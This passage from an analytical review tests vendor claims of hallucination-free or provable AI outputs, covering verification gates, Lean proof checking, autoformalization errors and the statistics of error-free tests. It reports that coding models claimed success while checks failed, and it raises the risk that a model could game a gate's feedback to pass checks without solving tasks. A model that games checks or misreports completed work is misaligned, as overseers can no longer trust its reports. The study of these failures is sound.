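The paper contains no theorem about HALO. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of the matching check on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people have marked statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support. They chose a threshold on one part of the collection and applied it to another. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded precision and recall figures.

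| | All three tasks | Turning data records into text |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,700 | 900 |
| Responses with a hallucination | 942 | 578 |
| Responses flagged | 1,912 | 842 |
| Responses released | 788 | 58 |
| Released responses with a hallucination | 149 | 28 |
| Share of released responses with a hallucination | 19% | 48% |

Răduță and colleagues call the check a strong signal for the task in the right-hand column, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.776. But a rule that flagged all 900 responses would score about 0.78, because so many of them contained hallucinations. A threshold chosen for this task alone might do better. The AUROC of 0.667 suggests the check ranks these responses only moderately well.

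The most effective part of the tested gate was another language model, which can also make mistakes. Two language models used as judges reached an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.85 across all tasks, compared with 0.64 for the fixed check. Averaging a judge's score with the fixed score did not improve AUROC.

Răduță and colleagues report these results openly and write that "containment is not elimination". They expect some hallucinations to escape, at a rate equal to the product of the layers' miss rates, but that formula holds only if the layers fail independently. They tested two of the six layers. Their results support the claim that checking and abstention can reduce errors, but not the title's claim of zero hallucinations.

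### HCRC

Pitsane and Mogale (2026), in *Heaviside Continuity of Rolling Coefficients for Eliminating Epistemic Entropy*, do prove a theorem. Their system, HCRC, supervises a language model that writes software. After each step, ordinary programs check whether certain files exist, contain required text and parse as valid code, and whether certain commands run successfully. The system combines the results into a verification score V and a confidence value C, both between 0 and 1. It moves on only if

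C × V ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. The theorem states that when τ = 1, the system moves on only if every check passes. Since neither C nor V can exceed 1, their product reaches 1 only when both equal 1. With the paper's settings, C rises to 1 as soon as every check passes, so the formula amounts to "continue only if all checks pass".

The theorem assumes that the checks are sound, meaning that when a check passes, "the corresponding property" holds. One check looks for the code that defines a login page. It is sound if the property is that the file contains that text, but not if the property is that the application has a working login page, because the text might be in a comment or the page might accept any password. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the text is there. Pitsane and Mogale acknowledge that it doesn't cover security or whether the program does what it should unless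 someone adds checks for them.

HCRC can still catch falsehoods. In a demonstration, Pitsane and Mogale gave it a prepared response claiming that a file called models.py existed. The software found no such file and stopped. This check has an advantage over most tests of factuality because a program can verify the claim directly by inspecting the disk.

Their main experiment tested 13 models on small, artificially generated programming tasks and measured the false-completion rate, the share of runs that end with a claim of success although at least one check fails. The gate reduced this rate from 7% (two of 30 tasks) to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and from 4% (one of 25) to zero for gpt-oss-120B. The rate fell for six other models without reaching zero. For the remaining five, including all three Claude models, it stayed the same, at between 20% and 40%.

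Pitsane and Mogale attribute most of the remaining cases to runs that ran out of retries, which the gate never certified as successful. They write that the rate would be "0% by construction" if only certified successes counted. That is correct, but it would also be true of a model that failed every task, so this zero isn't evidence that the software works.

They also tried a few problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. They checked only that the relevant files existed and parsed, and did not run the tests that show whether a fault is fixed. For the three models with results in both conditions, the false-completion rate was the same with and without the gate.

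Retries can increase the number of errors that an unsound check lets through. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 35% chance of being blocked. Without retries, five tasks in a hundred end in an undetected error. With up to three retries and the same chances each time, the number rises to about 7.6, because some retries produce wrong answers that pass. HCRC also tells the model which checks failed, which could steer it towards passing them without solving the task. Pitsane and Mogale found no such gaming in 25 tasks with one model, but still consider hidden tests necessary.

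### When the reference is wrong, incomplete or out of date

All three systems compare outputs with some reference, and faults in that reference affect them differently.

| | Licensing Oracle | HALO | HCRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Knowledge graph | Approved documents | Files and the results of checks |
| Wrong | Releases falsehoods that match the graph | Releases falsehoods that match the documents | Accepts code that passes a faulty test |
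| Incomplete | Abstains when a fact is missing | Should abstain if it finds nothing relevant | Accepts faults that no check covers |
| Out of date | Presents an old fact as current | Presents an old fact as current | Reads the current files, but may test for an old requirement |

The effect of an incomplete reference depends on what the gate does when it finds nothing. The Licensing Oracle abstains, so a missing fact reduces coverage but doesn't cause a false answer. Ancestor accepts a citation unless its rules find enough against it, so a missing rule lets fabricated citations through. A vendor that wants to avoid falsehoods should require positive evidence before releasing an answer, and accept more abstentions.

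Requiring evidence doesn't help when the evidence is wrong or outdated. HALO's monitoring tracks changes in quality scores, but if an insurer changed its limit on claims without updating the approved document, an answer that repeated the old limit would score the same as before. Someone has to check the document against the current policy, or give each entry an expiry date after which the gate blocks it.

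Ambiguous names cause similar errors, as "Georgia" did in the table of capitals. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that their system cannot resolve questions such as "Which Colorado?" or handle facts that change.

### When fixed code makes the decision

Fixed code can give a guarantee about actions. In the design Zowie describes, a language model talks to the customer while an ordinary program carries out the business process. When a customer asks to return something, the model identifies the request and extracts the order number. The program then retrieves the order, checks the date and product category against the company's policy, and issues the refund if the order qualifies. The model then tells the customer what happened.

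If the policy allows refunds within 30 days and the record shows a purchase 45 days ago, the program will refuse the refund, however persuasive the customer is and whatever the model writes. A company that needs to control payments has good reason to prefer this to letting the model interpret the policy.

The guarantee is possible because the company sets its own refund policy, so the code can define which refunds are acceptable. A database of rivers, by contrast, has to match the actual rivers, which its developers don't control. The company still has to code the policy it intended, keep accurate records and make sure the model has no other way to issue a refund.

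The program also depends on what the model extracts. If a customer has two recent orders and the model picks the wrong one, the program will apply the policy correctly to the wrong order. Zowie's claim that the process runs identically however the customer phrases the request is true only if the model extracts the same details each time. The company can reduce the risk by having the program check that the order belongs to the customer and ask for confirmation before paying. Zowie also offers more flexible "Playbooks" for less common requests, so a buyer should ask which processes run as fixed programs.

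None of this controls what the model tells the customer. After the program refuses a refund, the model might still write "Your refund is on its way". No money would leave the company, so the guarantee about the action would hold, but the customer might rely on the false statement. The model might also invent a delivery date or misstate the reason for the refusal.

A company can extend the guarantee to the message by having the program write that too. The program could insert the order number and its decision into a fixed sentence and send it without passing it through the model. The sentence would then be as reliable as the program and its records. Replies would be less conversational, and the company would have to decline any follow-up question that the fixed sentences don't cover, or pass it to a person or back to the language model.

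## Formal proof checkers and the step from language to logic

A proof checker is a gate whose soundness programmers can establish, provided that its inputs are formal statements. Systems that release an answer only after such a checker has accepted a proof of it have the strongest claim to be called "provable". In these systems, a language model can propose any argument, because a small program that contains no language model decides whether the argument is valid.

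*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives an example of what formal logic can add. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of credit, in lots of five, and use them for up to half the fee, but the senior discount then falls to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. The question is whether a senior with $35.40 can get in during the low season. The answer is yes, because buying $15 of credits for $9 lowers the total cost from $35.75 to $35.34. Two Claude models accepted the answer "no", while a logic solver found the cheaper option.

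Byron Cook, a vice president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025) that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, produces no false mathematical arguments because it uses the proof checker Lean, and that such tools return "I don't know" when they find no proof. AWS sells a product of this kind. *Position* (2026) argues that soundness is only probabilistic when a language model is the final judge, whereas a sound checker keeps its guarantee even if a language model wrote the formal statement. That is correct, but the guarantee applies to the formal statement, not to the user's question in ordinary language.

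### What the kernel guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its small kernel decides whether a proof is valid. Search programs and language models can help build the proof, but the kernel checks every step of the result. A bug in the search software can waste time, but it can't get an invalid step past the kernel, so users need to trust only the kernel.

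When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that

Γ ⊢ φ,

which means that the statement φ follows from Γ, the list of axioms, definitions and premises. It does not establish that the premises are true, or that φ means the same as the user's sentence. The kernel never receives the sentence.

Users also need to know what Γ contains, because an author can add axioms, and Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. For high-risk cases such as proof competitions, Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it again outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. According to the manual, the result is meaningful if that statement is correct and the isolation holds.

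### A refund, from sentence to proof and back

Suppose a shop's policy reads "Refunds within 30 days". On 1 August a customer writes, "I bought this kettle a month ago. Can I have my money back?" The purchase was on 1 July, and July has 31 days, so the customer bought the kettle 31 days ago. An automatic system might handle the request like this:

1. A language model has already turned the policy into a rule: if days ≤ 30, then refund.
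2. It turns the customer's message into a premise: days = 30.
3. A search program looks for a proof of "refund". It substitutes 30 for days, notes that 30 ≤ 30, and applies the rule.
4. The kernel checks these steps and accepts them.
5. The system turns the result back into a sentence: "You are entitled to a refund."

The reply is false under the shop's policy, even though the kernel correctly verified that "refund" follows from the rule and the premise. The error came from autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic, which translated "a month" as 30 days.

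Taking the date from the order record would give days = 31. The system could no longer prove "refund", but it couldn't prove "no refund" either, because the rule covers only purchases up to 30 days old. To prove "no refund", it would need another rule for older purchases, which the policy implies but doesn't state. The shop must also decide whether the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery.

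The wording of the final answer affects whether anyone can notice the error. "You are entitled to a refund" omits the number of days, but if the answer were "You bought the kettle 30 days ago, so you are entitled to a refund", the customer or a clerk could notice the mistake. A language model may also misstate a correct formal result when it puts it into words. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that models' explanations of formal access policies, which determine who may use which computer resources, are fluent but not reliably precise. Their tool lets a model simplify a description but rejects the result if it departs too far from the policy. In their user study, people's accuracy at reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

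### When the premises contradict each other

An and colleagues describe an airline policy that begins with a broad statement: if the flight operated and you didn't travel, you get no refund. Exceptions appear later in the document. The software turned both parts into rules without connecting them:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, then no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, then refund.

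The rules prove both "no refund" and "refund" for a passenger whom the airline turned away from a flight that operated, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. Because "refund" holds, "refund, or the airline owes the passenger a million euros" also holds, as an "or" statement needs only one true part. But "no refund" rules out the first part, so the airline owes the million euros. Every step is valid, so a kernel would accept the proof.

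Logicians call such a proof vacuous, because no possible situation satisfies its premises. AWS's software guards against this by testing whether the premises are compatible with the policy before it tests the conclusion. In the airline case, it returned "Impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules so a person could add the missing exception. No program can perform this test for every set of mathematical axioms, but AWS uses a restricted logic in which a solver can often do so. The test would not have caught the kettle error, because "days = 30" does not contradict the shop's policy.

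### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells this software as Automated Reasoning checks. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) offered "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. The AWS blog post *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't explain how the figure in its title was measured. In June 2026, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* still advertised "up to 99% accuracy".

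The service first uses language models to turn a policy document into rules and variables, which the customer can inspect and test. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. By default, the service continues only if the three translations agree. A solver then returns "Valid" if the conclusion follows from the policy and premises, "Invalid" if it contradicts them, and "Satisfiable" if it could be true or false.

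An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, provide the nearest published measurement. They altered a set of questions about policy documents, for example by removing a condition from a correct answer or reversing its claim. They have not released the altered set. They ran 563 examples three times each, using policies that no person had corrected.

| | Approved as "Valid" | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
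| Answer correct | 169 | 962 |
| Answer incorrect, incomplete or impossible to derive | 10 | 548 |

They report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions (1 − 10/1,689). Unlike the soundness of a gate, this measure allows some wrong approvals. A program that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67%. Of the 179 answers the service approved, ten (5.6%) were wrong. It approved only 15% of the correct answers, and its accuracy across all verdicts was 42.4%.

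An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that companies running chatbots want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. They add that an unapproved answer can go back to the model for revision or on to a member of staff. That is reasonable for a company that can accept the delay, and they report the low approval rate openly. But a customer who receives an approved answer faces a 5.6% chance that it is wrong, rather than the 0.6% measured across all requests.

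Using three translations instead of one cut the service's wrong approvals from 27 to ten, but also cut its correct approvals from 317 to 169. Human correction improved both in a small test of an airline's refund policy. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 others, down from two. About two-thirds of the test cases had been used in making the corrections, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

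The verdict also leaves out whatever the variables don't capture. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may find this valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service only reports its verdicts, so the customer's own software has to block the answer.

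### EG-VAR

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) goes further by building the source of each fact into the proof. Its system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables, and only the Lean kernel can label an answer VERIFIED.

The proof must start from attested evidence, a record that ordinary code creates when a tool queries a table. The record contains the query, the table's identity and the result, such as "the cell in this row of the column 'state' contains 'alabama'". The language model can request queries but cannot write these records. A separate list of axioms for each table, which Ren calls lifts, specifies which facts about cells count as evidence for which facts about the world. If the kernel rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and tries again. The system abstains if no proof passes within a fixed number of steps or if the list contains no suitable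 lift.

Ren proves that every VERIFIED answer rests on recorded tool results, approved lifts and a fixed set of other axioms, and that every accepted step passes the kernel. The theorems assume that the lifts and the code that runs the tools are correct. Ren explicitly excludes from the guarantee errors in translating the question into a formal goal. Most data corruption would also go unnoticed unless a separate check on the table caught it.

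In the first experiment, EG-VAR answered all 120 questions correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no kernel got 114 right. The questions were unambiguous and came with formal goals prepared in advance, so the experiment did not test translation from language to logic.

In the second experiment, Ren changed values in the tables to conflict with what the models had learned, for example by setting Italy's gross domestic product to $50. One test used extreme changes and the other used subtle ones, with 20 questions in each. EG-VAR followed the table on every question. Without the kernel, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it on 16 questions in the extreme test and 18 in the subtle test, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it on all 20 in both. These scores measure faithfulness to the table, so an answer that relied on the $50 figure would be marked VERIFIED even though it was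 false.

The third experiment had a language model write the formal goals. The counts below follow from Ren's percentages.

| Outcome for 120 questions | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 105 |
| Formal goal had the wrong meaning | 4 | 2 |
| Question was ambiguous | 5 | 5 |
| Reference answer was wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Abstained or gave up | 8 | 6 |

Ren describes the remaining failures as auditable, "not silent hallucinations". An auditor can compare the formal goal with the question. But the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong goal, and a user who sees only the answer and its label would see no sign of the error.

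### AI theorem provers

The translation problem mostly disappears if a person has already written the question in formal language. *Position* reports that a Lean-based prover from 2025 solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. The prover had no accepted proof for the other 5%, so it left those problems unanswered rather than answering them falsely. In September 2026, Axiom Prover led Lean's public leaderboard of harder problems with 264 solved. Reviewers examine whether each formal question is the right one before it joins that benchmark, and comparator checks the solutions.

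Research mathematics usually starts from ordinary prose. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI acknowledged that some proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

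Errors came to light within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version by then. Human readers can easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof checker's kernel will reject a step that depends on one.

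When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to compare the Lean statement and its definitions with the theorem in the manuscript. This is usually far less work than checking the argument, which the other 58% still require. Someone also has to take responsibility for the comparison. When OpenAI released ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped formalize them and took responsibility for their correctness.

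### How often translation changes the meaning

Lean rejects badly formed statements, but it cannot detect a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls this "semantic hallucination". The error types in *FormalRx* (2026) include missing premises, shifted ranges, confused units, and quantifiers that are too strong or too weak, as when "some" becomes "every".

The measured rates vary widely. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a figure from FormalMATH, an earlier collection of formal problems.

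| Work | What the software translated | Failures | How the researchers judged meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, cited in *Lean-GAP* | Mathematical problems | 60.7% of well-formed statements rejected | A separate check of meaning after the check of form |
| An and colleagues | Policies and answers about them | 5.6% of approvals wrong | Comparison of verdicts with labels based on human answers |
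| Ren | Questions about single tables | 3.3% (Sonnet) and 1.7% (Opus) | Comparison with prepared formal goals and reference answers |

These percentages have different denominators, so we can't use them to rank the systems. The first counts rejected drafts, including any good ones that the check rejected by mistake. The second counts only answers that survived a strict filter. Ren's questions had already been selected for clarity, and the model wrote its goals in a vocabulary prepared for each table. Ren also relies heavily on matching answers, which can miss a wrong goal that happens to give the right answer.

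Judging whether a formal statement has the right meaning is error-prone, and *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) reviews the usual methods. One method counts the statements that Lean accepts, but this includes any that have the wrong meaning. Some researchers use Lean to prove that a new statement is equivalent to a reference version, but this can reject a correct statement that takes a different form. Another method tests whether a statement has the consequences it should, but a wrong statement may pass every test. Mathematicians who know Lean remain reliable judges, but they cannot repeatedly check large collections.

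Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), the judge receives the original sentence and the Lean statement, without the proof, and decides whether they express the same proposition. Such judges also need testing, and *MechAlign* (2026) lists several collections with human labels for this purpose, from 200 pairs of statements to 3,752 examples. *MathAdv* (2026) used a second language model and a human expert to compare meanings in its own benchmark, and another expert made the final check.

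In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check translations into logic without a reference version. Their software formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into ordinary language, formalizes that, and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried it on Texas laws about transport and wildlife, and present agreement between the formulas as evidence of a faithful translation, but agreement cannot prove that the translation is faithful. In the refund example, "a month ago" becomes days = 30, which becomes "30 days ago", which becomes days = 30 again. The formulas agree even though the customer is actually a day late.

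*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the judge with fixed rules of grammar and meaning. The software derives possible readings of a sentence and certifies a formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. The guarantee holds only if every derived reading is an acceptable interpretation of the sentence. If the sentence is ambiguous, the software may certify a formula that matches a reading the speaker didn't intend.

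### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The gap between language and logic is small in mathematics, despite the 60.7% rejection rate, because mathematical terms have agreed definitions. Models often write the wrong formal statement, but specialists can usually determine whether it is wrong. Once they approve a statement, the kernel checks the proof.

The gap is also small for computer code with a full specification, since both are already formal. It is larger if the specification comes from prose. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a written policy into a specification, then produces checking code and a Lean proof that the code matches the specification. The proof doesn't show that the model translated the policy correctly.

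A company can narrow the gap for its own policies, for example by defining "30 days" as 30 days from delivery and publishing that wording. Cook recommends proof-based tools for questions such as who qualifies for family medical leave or how to use a software library correctly. He doubts that anyone could write axioms for a good poem or prove that a home furnace won't break. Even for policies, An and colleagues warn that numerical tables, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits can cause wrong translations.

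Some medical rules, such as a maximum daily dose, are easy to encode, but a claim like "This drug helps older patients" is much harder. A formal version needs an age limit, a measure of benefit and a comparison treatment, and its premises come from trials that later trials may overturn. Historians disagree about what it means for an alliance to cause a war, so anyone formalizing such a claim would have to choose one of the disputed meanings before the proof began.

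News has the further difficulty that the premises may be hours old and come from a single report that turns out to be wrong.

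## What an error-free test result shows

Many vendors rely on a test rather than a proof. They find no errors and report a score of 100%. Such a result is evidence that errors are uncommon, but if the test was small, the system could still make errors often enough for customers to notice.

### The limit set by zero errors

Suppose a system gives a false answer to each question with probability p, independently of its other answers. The probability that it answers n questions without an error is (1 − p)^n. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 15% chance of answering 37 questions without an error (0.95^37 ≈ 0.15), so an error-free test of that length is weak evidence that a system never gives false answers.

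Statisticians turn a clean run into a limit on p by ruling out the values that would have made it unlikely. With the usual cut-off, the limit is the value of p at which a clean run has a 5% probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Answers without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | About one in |
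|---|---|---|
| 37 | 7.8% | 13 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 330 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 10,000 |

No finite test can show that the error rate is zero. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free answers. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a product that gives a million answers a day would still give 100 false ones daily.

The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask and that the answers are independent. If a developer words each of 50 questions in 20 different ways, the 1,000 answers may provide little more information than 50 would, and the limit for 50 is 5.8%. Abstentions also reduce the number of answers tested. A system that declines 300 of 1,000 questions has given only 700 answers, so the limit on errors per answer is about 0.43%.

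Selective reporting can make the result worthless. If a company tests ten versions of a product, each wrong 5% of the time, on separate sets of 37 questions, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score. Fixing the errors and rerunning the same questions has a similar effect, because the developers have by then fitted the system to the test.

### Errors that the grader misses

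These limits assume that whoever marks the answers finds every error. If the grader catches only a share s of real hallucinations, its sensitivity, then detected errors occur at the rate p × s. A test with no detected errors limits p × s to about 3/n, and so limits the error rate to about

3/(n × s).

Sensitivity can be very low for some kinds of error. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports on a detector that compares a response with its input text. The detector's recall was 75.8% for obvious additions that the text doesn't support, but only 15.8% for obvious contradictions of it. If a grader caught errors at the lower rate, 1,000 answers with no detected error would be compatible with an error rate of 1.9%, instead of 0.3%.

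A developer can estimate s by planting known errors in answers and counting how many the grader detects. But the estimate will be too high if the system's real errors are mostly on questions that are also hard for the grader, as in this invented example.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 90% | 10% |
| Answers that are wrong | 1% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that the grader catches | 95% | 20% |

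A test with errors planted evenly across the questions would put the grader's sensitivity at 87.5%. In real use, 1,000 questions would produce 39 errors, 30 of them on hard questions. The grader would catch about 15 of the 39, so its real sensitivity is 37%.

Software engineers know this problem from systems in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about 1%. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report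 that experiments found much less benefit from multiple versions than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version.

In the worst case, the same language model filters a system's answers before release and then marks the test. If it gives the same verdict both times, it will find no errors in the released answers, however many there are. Its sensitivity to those errors is zero, so the test sets no upper limit on the error rate.

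### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation has a much stricter standard than 1 in 10,000. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini think this is reasonable, because it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They worry that nobody can test software long enough to show that it meets the requirement.

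They consider an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run without failure for as long as it already has. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion hours of error-free testing, or about 114,000 years. For a chatbot that has given 10,000 correct answers in a row, the formula gives even odds of at least one error in the next 10,000 and a 9% chance of no errors in the next 100,000.

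Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion with classical statistics. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a test of one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Correcting faults during testing doesn't help enough, since the remaining faults become rarer and harder to find. Based on how fast one program improved as programmers removed its bugs, Butler and Finelli calculated that the programmers would take 42 years to find the last bug they would need to fix to reach ultra-high reliability, even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

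An observer with good reason to trust the software beforehand can conclude more from an error-free test, but Littlewood and Strigini insist that such trust needs a scientific basis. They examine the argument that the development method has always worked before. If it has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. By this formula, a vendor with five error-free deployments would have a one-in-seven chance of failing in the sixth. Combining a good record with an error-free test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a dramatic improvement.

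Chatbot vendors seldom need to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Software can generate thousands of answers quickly, but marking them takes longer. If an expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, 30,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, which is expensive but possible. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would require three billion checked answers. Only an automatic grader could mark that many, and the vendor would then have to establish the grader's sensitivity.

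### Acurai's 37 answers

Wood and Forbes, who founded Acurai, posted their "100% Elimination" paper in 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They argue that all hallucinations occur when a model confuses two similar noun phrases, such as "calcium" and "magnesium". Acurai rewrites the input to keep such phrases apart. For example, it splits a question about the chemical and physical properties of both metals into four, turns the source passages into short factual sentences, and sends each question with facts about only one metal. It also replaces items such as citations and part numbers with placeholders, then restores them in the answer.

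Wood and Forbes tested this on RAGTruth, the same collection of annotated responses that Răduță and colleagues used. *RAGTruth* (2024) divides hallucinations into four types. An evident conflict directly contradicts the source, for example with a wrong number. A subtle conflict changes the source's meaning, often by substituting a term with different implications. The other two types are evident and subtle "baseless" information, which the source doesn't support. Wood and Forbes selected GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo responses that annotators had marked as containing conflicts. They then sent the same questions and passages to the same models through Acurai, and judged all 37 new answers to be faithful.

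The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for the success rate, but its title and abstract give it as 100%. The exact one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is about 7.8%, so the test result is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 13.

The test used only questions where the original model's answer carried a conflict label. The 7.8% is therefore a limit on the share of such failures that would remain after rewriting, and it does not directly limit the share of all answers that contain a hallucination. Some of the improvement may also not be due to Acurai, since a model that samples its words at random can get a question wrong once and right the next time. Sending the original questions to the models again without the rewriting would have measured this effect, but the paper reports no such comparison.

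The test also did not examine whether the rewriting makes correct answers wrong. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its responses to RAGTruth's question-answering tasks. At that rate, 1,000 responses would include 44 with hallucinations and 956 without. If Acurai repaired all 44 but introduced a hallucination into 5% of the others, about 48 responses would contain hallucinations, slightly more than before.

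An example in Wood and Forbes's paper suggests how this could happen. The source describes calcium as a conductor of electricity "but a poor one" compared with most other metals. Acurai rewrites this as "Calcium is a conductor of electricity." An answer that repeats the rewritten sentence is faithful to the source but omits a qualification that the original passage would have given the model.

The selection also leaves out both baseless types, so the test doesn't show whether keeping noun phrases apart prevents a model from adding unsupported details. These types account for most of the hallucinated text in the question-answering data that *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* examines, where conflicts make up only about 7.5% of it, measured in characters.

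Wood and Forbes set aside RAGTruth's annotations and compared the answers with the source passages, because the dataset has flaws. One passage about reheating chicken jumps from step 1 to step 4, and the passage on minimum wages contradicts itself. An annotator also marked "late 18th century" as a conflict with "late 1700s", although the two mean the same. Wood and Forbes published the answers so that others could check them.

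But the judges were the company's founders, who knew which system had produced the answers. The paper reports no second marker, and we don't know what share of real errors the founders would catch. If they caught 70%, the limit would rise from 7.8% to about 11%. The mislabelled century also casts doubt on Wood and Forbes's statement that every original response in their four datasets was a hallucination. If any response was mislabelled in the same way, it contained no hallucination to eliminate.

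The paper lists other limitations. Each question came with three passages, nearly all of them relevant, whereas modern systems may send hundreds. The experiment tested only one family of models, and the extra processing raises costs. Acurai's web page *100% Hallucination-Free AI* calls the RAGTruth test "extensive" and promises "factually correct and faithful responses every time", although the experiment measured only faithfulness, on 37 questions.

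### Wrong labels in benchmarks

Wood and Forbes complained about a correct answer that an annotator had marked as wrong. Annotators also miss hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined set. The two sets differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators marked no hallucination while the refined labels contain at least one. In one case, the source says an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators did not mark this as an error. The most common type of newly marked error was a generalization that went further than the source.

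The refined labels may also contain mistakes, so these counts don't give an exact error rate for the original. But they show a risk in using benchmark labels to measure a grader's sensitivity. If the annotators and the grader overlook the same error, nobody counts it as a miss, and the estimate of s is too high.

Benchmarks can contain wrong reference answers. Ren found two in a set of 120 questions about tables. If 1% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and a program marks answers by comparing them with the references, a system that is always right will score 99%. A system can score 100% only by repeating the benchmark's mistakes. A perfect score on a large benchmark is therefore a reason to check whether the system has seen the reference answers.

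### An outside test of legal research tools

The Stanford evaluation mentioned earlier, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), shows how much an outside test's results can differ from a vendor's own. It tested three tools from companies that had advertised protection against hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

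The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions without knowing how the tools would perform, and registered them publicly before the main test. Of these, 80 were on general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 were on points of law that vary by place or have changed over time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers did most of the testing in March and April 2024 and tested Westlaw's tool in May.

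People with legal expertise graded every answer and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. To check the grading, another person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades, and agreed on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
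| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | Nearly half |

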